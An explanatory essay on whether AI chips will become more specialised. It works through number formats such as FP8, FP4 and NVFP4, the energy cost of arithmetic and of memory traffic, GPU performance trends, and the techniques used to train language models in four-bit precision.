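# Will AI hardware become much more specialised? Limits on numerical precision and the pace of architecture change

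## What it means for AI hardware to be specialised

AI hardware means the chips that train neural networks and then run them for users. Most are either graphics processing units (GPUs), which NVIDIA and others first designed for video games, or the large cloud companies' custom accelerators, of which Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best known. Both owe much of their speed to specialisation. Their designers gave up some ability to run arbitrary programs so that the chips could do neural network arithmetic faster and with less energy. They did this partly by using fewer bits per number and partly by fitting the circuits to the operations that neural networks use. Forecasters of AI progress have to assume how much more can be gained in each of these ways, because that affects how much computing power AI developers will have in five or fifteen years.

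### What the chips compute

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, a very long list of numbers, and running the network combines those weights with an input. For a language model, the input is text, which software cuts into word fragments called tokens before turning each token into a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies that list by a large table of weights, an operation called matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as mostly a sequence of these multiplications with small steps in between. One part of the sequence, attention, relates each token to the tokens before it.

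*Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that matrix multiplications and closely related operations made up 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic in training one layer of BERT, an early transformer, but took only 61 per cent of the time. The remaining time went on steps with almost no arithmetic, many of which run only as fast as data can reach the chip's circuits. A chip that multiplied matrices instantly but ran the other steps at the same speed would therefore have sped up that layer by a factor of about two and a half.

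Data has to travel because the weights do not fit on the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, at 140 gigabytes when each weight takes sixteen bits. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, an unusually large amount, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Amin Vahdat, the company's chief technologist for AI infrastructure. The weights are instead stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

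The effect of this data movement differs between the two phases of running a language model. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time and must finish each token before starting the next. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that arithmetic speed often limits prefill, which resembles training, while memory limits decode.

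A little counting shows why. Suppose the input is 2,000 tokens long. In prefill the chip can fetch a weight once and use it 2,000 times, while in decode, with a single user, it fetches the weight and uses it once. Each use is one multiplication and one addition, and a sixteen-bit weight occupies two bytes, so decode performs about one operation per byte moved and prefill about 2,000. This ratio is the arithmetic intensity of the work. A chip's attainable speed is then the smaller of two numbers:

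attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Eight stacks of HBM3E, the memory on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, can deliver at most about 10 terabytes a second, by Ma and Patterson's figures. Plain decoding reads all 140 gigabytes of LLaMA-3 70B's weights for each token, so a single user could get at most about 70 tokens a second, however fast the multipliers are.

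Decode also has to fetch the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, which attention needs at every step. For LLaMA-3 70B, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. A company serving many users can batch their requests and fetch the weights once for the whole batch, but each user still has a separate cache. Whether memory or arithmetic limits each phase therefore depends on the workload. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, acknowledges that large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit and that very short inputs push prefill towards the memory limit.

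### How a chip writes a number

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store or compute with one number, and the number format is the rule for encoding a value in those bits. The formats that matter here are floating-point formats, which are scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give a power of two, which sets the number's rough size. The mantissa bits give the digits after a leading 1, which the format doesn't store.

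NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* gives the example of 0.3952, which is 1.5808 × 2⁻² in floating-point notation. The mantissa therefore has to store 0.5808. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so its mantissa can only store multiples of 1/128. The nearest is 74/128, which makes the stored value 0.39453. With three mantissa bits, the mantissa can only store multiples of 1/8. The nearest is 5/8, which makes the stored value 0.40625. FP4, with one mantissa bit and two exponent bits, cannot represent any value between 0 and 0.5.

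| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Stored value for 0.3952 | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.39520001 | 0.000004% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.39453 | 0.17% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 0.40625 | 2.8% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 27% |

Exponent bits determine a format's range, and designers have often been more reluctant to cut them than mantissa bits. BF16 keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) reported that networks trained with BF16 matched FP32 results with no change of settings, whereas the older FP16, which has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, needed tuning. Eight bits in total are too few for both wide range and fine precision, so Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues defined two versions in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022). E4M3 (four exponent bits, three mantissa bits) goes up to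 448, and they recommend it for weights and for activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. E5M2 goes up to 57,344 with coarser steps, and they recommend it for gradients, which training uses to correct the weights.

*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists FP4's sixteen codes, which represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6 and a redundant negative zero. Rounding 0.3952 to the nearest of these values, 0.5, gives an error of 27 per cent, which would be too large to be usable. The formats in use reduce such errors through block scaling, which gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. With a factor of 1/4, the chip stores 0.3952 as 1.5 quarters, or 0.375, and the error falls to 5 per cent. MXFP4 uses groups of 32 and scale factors that are powers of two. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16 and finer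 scale factors.

A chip that computes in four bits still uses higher precision for some operations. In NVIDIA's training software, multiplications by weight matrices run in the low-precision format, attention uses a higher-precision format by default, and some steps always run in FP32. Training also commonly keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, because rounding can erase a small correction to a low-precision weight. Low precision is thus a specialisation of the multipliers, which remain useful for any network that consists mainly of matrix multiplication, unlike circuits built for one network design.

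### From general chips to fixed ones

Processors lie on a range from flexible to efficient. The central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop is at the flexible end and runs any program tolerably well. A GPU is worse at a program that has to proceed step by step, and much better at one that repeats the same calculation over many numbers at once. Google built the TPU around matrix multiplication from the start. According to Peake, the first TPU had 29 times the throughput of a CPU on neural networks and 80 times the energy efficiency. Fixed-function chips, such as the video circuits in a television, are at the efficient end. They perform a single task and cannot be reprogrammed for another.

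The usual term for specialised chips, "application-specific integrated circuit" (ASIC), causes some confusion because it covers both a TPU, which runs almost any neural network, and a chip that runs exactly one. Three narrower levels of specialisation are more useful.

A phase-specific chip is still programmable, but its designers have balanced its arithmetic and memory for inference (running trained models), or for just one stage of inference, prefill or decode. An architecture-specific chip has circuits designed for one family of models, such as transformers, though it can load different weights. The start-up Etched is designing a chip of this kind. A model-specific chip has the weights of one trained model built into its circuits, so running a different model requires a different chip. The company Taalas has hard-wired a version of Llama 3.1 8B in this way.

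Chipmakers now design chips for particular phases of AI work, such as training or decode. In January 2026 Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. In April Google split its TPU line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, although Vahdat stresses that both can run varied workloads. By August NVIDIA had the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator designed to reduce delays in decode, in full production. NVIDIA had also announced a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, but ServeTheHome reports that the company more or less set it aside in 2026 to concentrate on decode.

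People who argue over whether AI hardware will become more specialised often mean different levels of specialisation. Those who say that it plainly will can point to the TPU 8i and the Groq chip, and they are right at that level. Those who hope for a large jump in performance mostly mean architecture-specific or model-specific chips. The sceptics' main objection is that models change faster than anyone can design and manufacture a chip. This applies to architecture-specific and model-specific chips, but has little force against a programmable chip with more memory bandwidth. Some sceptics mean none of these three levels. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Robert Wiblin suggested that specialisation had given AI chips a gain of 10 to 100 times that nobody could repeat, "because the chip has already been specialised". He was talking about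 the move away from CPUs, which was indeed a one-off gain, but that leaves open how much a transformer-only chip would gain over a GPU.

### How the question entered forecasting

Wiblin's guest, Lennart Heim, who trained as an electrical engineer, had raised the matter two years earlier. His 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* examined the assumptions about computing power in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Heim argued that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, was a poor guide to AI hardware, because changing the kind of chip can raise performance much faster than adding transistors does. He used Bitcoin to illustrate where such changes might lead.

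Bitcoin miners compete to compute a function called SHA-256 as many times as they can. As *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) describes, SHA-256 turns a message into a 256-bit number by cutting it into 512-bit chunks and putting each through the same 64 rounds of operations. The computation is the same for every miner and doesn't change from year to year, so a designer can build the rounds directly into a chip and leave out everything else. Miners began with CPUs, then moved to GPUs, chips with rewirable circuits (FPGAs), and finally fixed-function chips. The fixed-function chips were orders of magnitude more efficient, and Heim observed that mining with anything else no longer made economic sense. (Heim's text names SHA-1, an older function, instead of SHA-256.)

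AI had a large enough market for the same specialisation, but it had not happened by 2021. Heim's explanation was that AI developers, unlike miners, have no single function to build for, because "there is not the one AI function". He thought the field might converge on certain building blocks, and that if chipmakers then built for one specific architecture, orders of magnitude of progress would follow. He added that the field as a whole might never converge in this way.

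The evidence for the size of that expected gain is weaker than the Bitcoin comparison. Heim supported it with a table comparing the best AI chips with the best CPUs. But AI developers had moved from CPUs to specialised chips years before, so the table measures a gain they already had. There is no reason to expect a transformer-only chip to gain as much over a GPU or TPU, which already has matrix units and low-precision formats. Bitcoin's later history is also a reason for caution, because once the function was in silicon, the gains became smaller and came to depend on the manufacturing process, according to *A Generalised Logical Layered Architecture for Blockchain Technology* (2021). *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) cites the researchers Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who expect specialisation in general to hit an "accelerator wall", because it makes better use of a given number of transistors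 and its returns shrink when that number stops growing.

Heim took the economic side of his argument from Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. For decades, they argue, CPUs improved so quickly that buyers did better to wait for the next one than to pay for a custom design. As that progress slowed, computing began to split into a fast lane, where applications with enough demand get specialised processors, and a slow lane, where the rest stay on general chips that hardly improve. In their model, a specialised chip with a twofold advantage had to sell about a million units to repay its development cost when CPUs improved by 48 per cent a year, but only 81,000 when they improved by 8 per cent.

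Heim placed AI among the "fast lane" applications that benefit from specialised chips, and few would now disagree. The same model is less favourable to further specialisation, because a new chip must now compete with GPUs and TPUs, which are still improving. Vahdat claims 80 per cent better performance per dollar for the TPU 8i than for the preceding generation, which Google had released only in November 2025. Some of that improvement comes from designing the chip for inference, but a start-up with a still narrower chip has to exceed all of it. On Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, an architecture-specific chip with a modest advantage faces the same difficulty as specialised chips did when general-purpose processors improved by 48 per cent a year.

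They also list the properties that make a calculation suit specialised hardware. It should split into many parallel parts, stay stable and arrive at regular intervals, need few memory accesses per operation, and tolerate fewer digits of precision. Neural networks are clearly parallel. Training and prefill need few memory accesses per operation, but decode needs many. In the appendix of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim asks about precision and stability. The precision question is what the smallest bit-width is at which developers can train a network, and the stability question is whether someone could design hardware that runs transformers significantly faster.

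When he wrote, the formats in common use had between eight and 32 bits, and the eight-bit ones were mostly for inference. NVIDIA now documents a recipe for training with four-bit numbers. A two-bit number can take only four values, so precision can be halved only a few more times, wherever the limit turns out to be. Architecture change limits specialisation because hardware takes much longer to develop than software, as Vahdat remarks of Google's own chips. A circuit built for one kind of attention is worth building only if models still use that kind several years later.

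## What fewer bits save on a chip

If precision can halve only a few more times, it matters how much each halving saves, which differs between parts of a chip. Multipliers shrink much faster than the number of bits, while wires and memory traffic shrink in proportion to it. The circuit that adds up the products shrinks least, and at four bits it uses a large share of the resources.

### Why multipliers shrink fastest

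A chip multiplies two binary numbers much as children learn to do long multiplication, by multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Two four-digit numbers give 16 one-digit products and two eight-digit numbers give 64, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. In a floating-point format, the chip multiplies only the mantissas this way. It adds the exponents, since 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷.

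An FP16 mantissa has 11 bits, counting the leading 1 that isn't stored. An FP8 (E4M3) mantissa has 4 and an FP4 mantissa has 2. A multiplier has to multiply every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other, so it handles 121 one-bit products for FP16, 16 for FP8 and 4 for FP4. BF16 has a shorter mantissa than FP16, at 8 bits, and needs 64.

An integer adder needs about one small circuit per bit, so its size grows in proportion to the number of bits. Floating-point addition takes more steps. To add 1.5 × 2³ to 1.25 × 2⁻², the chip has to shift one number until the digits line up, add, and then shift the result back into standard form. *INT v.s. FP* (2025), a comparison of integer and floating-point formats, includes a gate-count model of these steps. In the model, the lined-up sum is 24 bits wide for FP8, which is the model's maximum, and 10 bits wide for FP4. Going from FP8 to FP4 therefore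 shrinks the adder by a factor of only 2.4, compared with four for the multiplier.

For wires and memory, the saving is simply proportional to the reduction in bits. A 64-bit connection can carry four 16-bit numbers or sixteen 4-bit ones. Block scaling reduces the saving slightly because the scale factors must be stored too. NVFP4 has an eight-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so it takes up 4.5 bits per number. MXFP8, the block-scaled form of FP8, has one for every 32 and takes up 8.25 bits per number.

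### What each operation costs in energy

The best-known energy figures come from a 2014 chip conference talk by the engineer Mark Horowitz, and Vivienne Sze reproduces them in her slides. They are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, and apply to a 45-nanometre manufacturing process that is long out of date.

| Operation | 8-bit integer | 32-bit integer | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point |
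|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Multiplying 32-bit integers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit integers, and adding them takes about three times as much, which is close to what counting digits predicts. Reading 32 bits took 5 pJ from a small on-chip memory (SRAM) and 640 pJ from off-chip memory (DRAM).

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) collects more recent figures: about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation, 0.6 pJ to send one bit across a chip, and about 5 pJ to read one bit from DRAM. By these figures, fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM uses as much energy as 530 operations, compared with 290 multiplications by the 2014 figures. The two sets come from different chips and different ways of measuring, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the energy needed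 for arithmetic seems to have fallen faster than the energy needed to read memory.

Chips remain usable because they use each fetched number many times. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes how Google's TPU uses fetched data more than 100 times by means of a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that each pass their numbers to a neighbour. Even so, a DRAM fetch of 80 pJ spread over 100 uses adds 0.8 pJ to each, several times the energy of the arithmetic. Decode for a single user has no such reuse, so the fetch takes nearly all the energy. Storing the weights in NVFP4 instead of 16 bits then cuts energy use by about 70 per cent, even if the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying.

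### A multiply-add at 16, 8 and 4 bits

The basic step of matrix multiplication is the multiply-add, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The circuit that holds the total, the accumulator, has to be wider than the inputs because one output may be the sum of thousands of products. In a narrow format, the later products would be lost to rounding once the total grew large. Many chips therefore accumulate in FP32 whatever the input format.

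The 2014 figures allow a rough estimate of how this affects the savings, assuming that the energy of a multiplication is proportional to the square of the mantissa length and that each product is added separately to an FP32 total. Applying scale factors also takes energy. In *INT v.s. FP*, the power-of-two factors of MXFP8 need two small integer additions per group of 32 products, which use negligible energy. The finer factors of NVFP4 need two floating-point multiplications per group of 16 products, or about 0.14 pJ per product at 1.1 pJ per multiplication.

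| Energy per multiply-add (pJ) | FP16 | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| FP32 addition | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scale factors | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

On these assumptions, going from 16 bits to 8 saves nearly half the energy, but going from 8 to 4 saves nothing. Multiplication already uses so little of the total energy at 8 bits that reducing it further can't help much. The scale factors also use more energy than the multiplication they are needed for.

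A sensible designer would avoid this circuit, though, because a chip can sum a few products in a narrower shared adder and then add the result to the FP32 total once. *TransDot* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic unit that does this. In each clock cycle it takes in two pairs of FP16 numbers, four pairs of FP8 or eight pairs of FP4, and adds all their products to one FP32 total. In simulations of the finished layout on a 12-nanometre process, a multiply-add took 3.6 pJ at 16 bits, 1.7 pJ at 8 and 0.8 pJ at 4. Each halving of the bit width therefore still saves about half the energy per multiply-add, because the unit uses roughly 7 pJ per cycle in every mode but computes twice as many products.

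This is evidence against simple diminishing returns, but it probably overstates the benefit of the four-bit mode. The unit has circuits wide enough for FP32, and the 16-bit mode spreads their overhead over only two products. The unit's formats also lack the block scale factors that four-bit numbers need in practice.

Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, avoided both problems by generating a separate circuit for each combination of formats. They simulated these circuits on a 28-nanometre process, all at the same throughput, and included on-chip storage and data movement. With power-of-two scale factors, the FP8 design drew 64.5 milliwatts and the FP4 design drew 38.3, which is 41 per cent less. These figures equal about 0.63 and 0.37 pJ per multiply-add. One of the finer scale formats they tested added about a fifth to the FP4 design's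 power, which reduces the saving to 28 per cent. Even with power-of-two scale factors, the area of the whole system fell by only 14 per cent.

The widths inside their circuits explain most of this. By their formulas, the sum of four FP8 products needs 39 bits, while the sum of four FP4 products needs 11. The accumulator adds 9 bits in both cases, and a scale factor as fine as NVFP4's adds another 9. So in a four-bit circuit with fine scales, 18 of the 29 bits do not depend on the precision of the inputs. Across the formats that Zhao and colleagues broke down, the accumulator took up 39 to 66 per cent of the multiply-add circuit, and a scale multiplier took up as much as 36 per cent.

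The gate-count model in *INT v.s. FP* gives a more favourable result, with NVFP4 using 0.55 times the energy and 0.54 times the area of MXFP8. It includes the accumulator and the scale factors but leaves out wiring and storage. Together, these designs suggest that moving from eight bits to four saves between a quarter and a half of the energy of arithmetic. Moving from four bits to two would very likely save less, because the FP4 multiplier has only four one-digit products left to remove.

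Designers can still save energy in other parts of the circuit. *MIAO* (2026) estimated that cutting the accumulator's mantissa from seven bits to five in a grid of MXFP8 multipliers would reduce the grid's energy use by 13.9 per cent and its area by 12.7 per cent. Cutting the accumulator's exponent from eight bits to five would save less than 3 per cent of either. The accumulator's width also depends on the input format, because numbers with a wider range need a wider sum. *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) gives a minimum accumulator width of 43 bits for E4M3 and 73 bits for E5M2, although both are eight-bit formats.

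Integer formats avoid the problem of lining up digits. In the *INT v.s. FP* model, a four-bit integer format with NVFP4's scaling needs 38 per cent less energy than NVFP4 itself. Switching formats would bring that gain only once, but it would not require cutting more bits. NVIDIA has been moving away from integer formats. In Epoch AI's hardware data, the speed of its chips on eight-bit integers falls from 5,000 trillion operations a second on the GB200 to about 160 trillion on the later Blackwell Ultra.

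### What shipped chips have gained

*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, compared the peak speeds of AI chips in lower-precision formats with their speeds in ordinary FP32 arithmetic. On average, chips were about 8 times faster in 16-bit floating point, 13 times faster with eight-bit integers and 18 times faster with four-bit integers. A later update raised the 16-bit figure to 11 and left the eight-bit figure at 13.

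Most of the speedup from FP32 to 16-bit formats can't come from using fewer bits alone. The 16-bit speeds are measured on tensor cores, NVIDIA's name for circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction, and the FP32 baseline doesn't use them. The H100, a GPU from 2022, runs about 7 times faster in TF32, a 19-bit format for tensor cores, than in ordinary FP32. FP16 doubles that speed, and eight-bit integers double it again. Epoch AI cautions that the H100 is probably better optimised for these lower-precision formats, so the speedup isn't all due to using fewer bits.

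The averages also mix different sets of chips, which makes the gain from one format to the next look smaller than it is. Within a single NVIDIA chip, the gain has usually been a factor of two. Halving the bits shrinks a multiplier fourfold, but the gain is smaller because a connection of fixed width can deliver only twice as many numbers to the multipliers. *INT v.s. FP* uses a factor of two for the same reason in its model of a mixed eight-bit and four-bit chip.

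*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) measures chip speed at a constant 16 bits to exclude gains from changing format. Speed grew by 36 per cent a year, which Rahman attributes to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Halving the precision and doubling the speed is therefore equivalent to about 2.3 years of this progress, and going from 16 bits to 4 is equivalent to 4.6 years. A forecaster who fits a line through each year's fastest advertised speed, whatever its format, will include the gains from lower precision in the trend and project them forward.

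Advertised speeds include another doubling that has nothing to do with precision. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip zeros when half of the weights in each small group are zero, and the company often quotes the speed for this case, called structured sparsity. Epoch AI's update seems to use one such figure when it states that the H100 is 59 times faster with eight-bit integers than in FP32, because the speeds in its own table give about 30. In Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a chart of NVIDIA's inference speeds rises from 125 trillion operations a second for the V100 to 4,000 trillion for the H100, a factor of 32. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2, going from 16 bits to 8 for another factor of 2, and everything else for the remaining factor of 8.

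The next table gives the peak speed of one GPU without sparsity, in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second). Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's data. The Rubin figures come from the hardware news site Wccftech, which also reports that Rubin's four-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's. That implies about 10 petaflops for Blackwell. The eight-bit speeds are for integers, except Rubin's, which is for FP8.

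| GPU | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit floating point | Gain over the GPU above at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.125 | – | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | 0.62 | – | 2.5× |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 3.2× |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 2.5× |
| Rubin | 2026 | – | 17.5 | 35 | 3.5× |

(Rubin can also compute in 16 bits, but its gain over Blackwell is the same at 8 bits and at 4, so either comparison will do.)

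The table's rows show the gain from lower precision, and its columns show the gain from everything else. From the V100 at 16 bits to Blackwell at 4 bits, peak speed rose 80-fold in seven years. Lower precision contributed a factor of 4 and everything else a factor of 20, so precision accounts for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI estimates that the new formats and tensor cores together account for about half of the growth since they were introduced. The estimates are compatible because Epoch AI starts from ordinary FP32, so its figure includes the jump to tensor cores, which the V100 already had.

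Part of the factor of 20 also comes from more silicon in each GPU rather than better technology. A Blackwell GPU has two large dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, while the H100 has one, so Blackwell's gain of 2.5 at equal precision is only about 1.25 per die. Rubin also has two dies, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print, with 336 billion transistors in total. Since the number of dies didn't change, its gain of 3.5 owes more to denser circuits and better design than Blackwell's did.

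Rubin's gain also came without a cut in precision, since it and Blackwell both go down to four bits. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin is higher, at 50 petaflops for NVFP4 inference, or five times Blackwell. The difference from 35 probably comes from NVIDIA's "adaptive compression", which is meant to speed up NVFP4 inference. If so, the 50-petaflop figure depends on the data being compressible, and 35 is better for comparison with older chips.

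All of these are peak rates for matrix multiplication, and the other steps in a model don't speed up with it. According to Epoch AI's 2023 report, training typically reaches 20 to 70 per cent of the peak. The energy savings are limited too. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, or 0.7 pJ per operation for the whole chip. If the arithmetic itself takes about 0.15 pJ, the figure given in the 2023 collection, roughly four-fifths of the energy goes elsewhere, and using fewer bits reduces that part only where it means moving less data.

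Halving the size of numbers may help memory more than arithmetic. It lets the same memory deliver twice as many numbers in the same time. Epoch AI's 2023 report found that memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, so the halving is equivalent to about four years of progress in bandwidth, compared with 2.3 years in arithmetic speed.

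## How models are trained and run in four bits

Recent NVIDIA chips multiply four-bit numbers two or three times as fast as eight-bit ones, but developers can use that speed only if the model still works after so much rounding. In 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used an eight-bit format, FP8, for its large model DeepSeek-V3 during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. FP8 soon became a common choice for pretraining, and *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that eight-bit formats suit frontier models. Using four bits required several new techniques, and even with them developers keep part of the model at higher precision.

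### Why plain four-bit numbers fail

Each training step has a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass, every layer multiplies activations by weights, and the software then computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradients with two more matrix multiplications per layer. One produces the weight gradients, and the other produces the activation gradients that the preceding layer needs. To run all three multiplications in four bits, the software has to round weights, activations and gradients.

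FP4 has seven positive values, from 0.5 to 6. To fit a group of numbers to these values, the software divides them all by a scale factor that turns the largest into 6. Anything smaller than a twenty-fourth of the largest number then rounds to zero. Transformers tend to produce a few activations far larger than the rest, and one such outlier can make all the other numbers that share its scale factor round to zero. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, points out that the error depends on the ratio of the extreme value to the typical one, so better rounding alone can't remove it.

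Gradients are even more sensitive to rounding. Many are so small that rounding to the nearest value always turns them into zero, and the corresponding weights aren't updated. Rounding can also push values consistently in one direction, and this bias accumulates over thousands of steps, whereas random errors largely cancel.

Rounded weights can also be unstable, because the software rounds the master weights again at each step. If a scaled master weight drifts from 2.49 to 2.51, the rounded weight jumps from 2 to 3, and it may jump back one step later. Wang and colleagues note that this oscillation does the most harm late in training, when the model needs only fine adjustments.

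Together these effects can stop a model from learning at all. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) first used NVFP4 with ordinary rounding for every linear layer (every multiplication by a table of weights). The models diverged early, meaning the loss climbed instead of falling.

### A scale factor for every small block

Block scaling confines the damage from an outlier to the other numbers in its block, of which there are 31 in MXFP4 and 15 in NVFP4. Because its blocks are larger, MXFP4 uses only 4.25 bits per number, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4. NVFP4's scale factors are finer because each is an FP8 (E4M3) number, which can take values between the powers of two that MXFP4 uses.

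For example, a shortened block might contain just four numbers, 3.75, −1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The ideal scale factor is the largest number divided by 6, or 0.625. E4M3 can store 0.625 exactly, so in NVFP4 the chip divides each number by 0.625, rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value, and later multiplies by 0.625. MXFP4's scale factor must be a power of two. A factor of 0.5 would turn 3.75 into 7.5, which is beyond FP4's range, so NVIDIA's software rounds the factor up to 1.

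| Original number | MXFP4 code (scale 1) | Recovered | NVFP4 code (scale 0.625) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3.75 |
| −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

NVFP4 represents all four numbers more accurately and doesn't round the smallest to zero. MXFP4 leaves the code 6 unused here, and in the worst case it leaves 4 unused as well. Neither format handles a very large outlier well. If the first number were 30 instead of 3.75, the NVFP4 scale factor would be 5 and the other three numbers would all round to zero.

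NVFP4's scale factors are finer but cover a narrower range, since E4M3 stops at 448. NVFP4 therefore adds a second scale factor, in FP32, for each whole table of numbers. NVIDIA's Rubin chips can do without the second factor. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubin's scale factors as having five exponent bits, three mantissa bits and no sign bit, which gives enough range for one factor per block. In the paper's test on a model with four billion weights, this single factor worked as well as NVFP4's two.

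Researchers disagree about how much the finer factors help in training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares NVFP4 with MXFP4 on a model with eight billion weights, trained on one trillion tokens. The final loss was about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Wang and colleagues at AMD found no such difference when they trained a 20-billion-weight model to a target loss. Both formats took 20 per cent more steps than BF16.

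The AMD team then reduced MXFP4's excess to 5 per cent by suppressing oscillation. Over each window of 200 steps, their software compares how far a rounded weight and its master weight have travelled. If the rounded weight has travelled more than four times as far, the software sets the master weight to the rounded value, which lies away from the thresholds at which its rounded value would change. This takes little computation and seems worth doing, but the evidence that it makes MXFP4 as good as NVFP4 is weak. The AMD runs covered only about two billion tokens, and the team measured the loss so rarely that 5 per cent was the smallest excess they could have detected.

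### Protecting gradients and sensitive layers

NVIDIA's 2025 recipe adds four things to block scaling. One is the random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a block before rounding so that no single number sets the scale. Each new number is the sum of all the old ones, some with their signs flipped, divided by the square root of the block's length. The block (12, 0, 0, 0), for example, becomes (6, 6, 6, 6). If the software mixes both inputs of a multiplication, the mixing cancels:

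(A H)(Hᵀ B) = A B

Here A and B are the two tables of numbers, H is the mixing table, and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, which undoes H. The random part is an extra set of sign flips, which makes a regular pattern in the data unlikely to produce new outliers.

Mixing doesn't always help, because FP4 has no value between 4 and 6 and so rounds a block of similar large numbers coarsely. Without the extra sign flips, mixing turns the outlier block above (30, −1.2, 0.6, 0.2) into 14.8, 15.8, 14.0 and 15.4, which all round to the same code. In NVIDIA's tests on a model with 1.2 billion weights, the transform lowered the loss when applied to the multiplication that produces weight gradients and raised it when applied to either of the other two multiplications. The 2025 recipe uses it only for weight gradients.

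Stochastic rounding removes the bias that ordinary rounding introduces into gradients. If a gradient scales to 0.1, ordinary rounding always gives 0, whereas stochastic rounding gives 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.1. But stochastic rounding also makes individual errors larger, which matters more than bias for weights and activations. NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-weight model trained stably with stochastic rounding of gradients but diverged with stochastic rounding of either weights or activations.

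A block must run along the direction in which the chip adds up products, and for weights this direction changes between the forward and backward passes. Ordinary blocks would therefore round the same weights differently in each pass, and the backward pass would compute the gradient for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA's recipe avoids this by giving each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale factor, which works in both directions but fits the weights less closely.

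About 15 per cent of the linear layers stay in higher precision, most of them at the end of the network, where four-bit rounding causes the largest errors in the weight gradients. Attention's own multiplications, the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and the output layer also stay in higher precision. The accumulated gradients stay in FP32, like the master weights.

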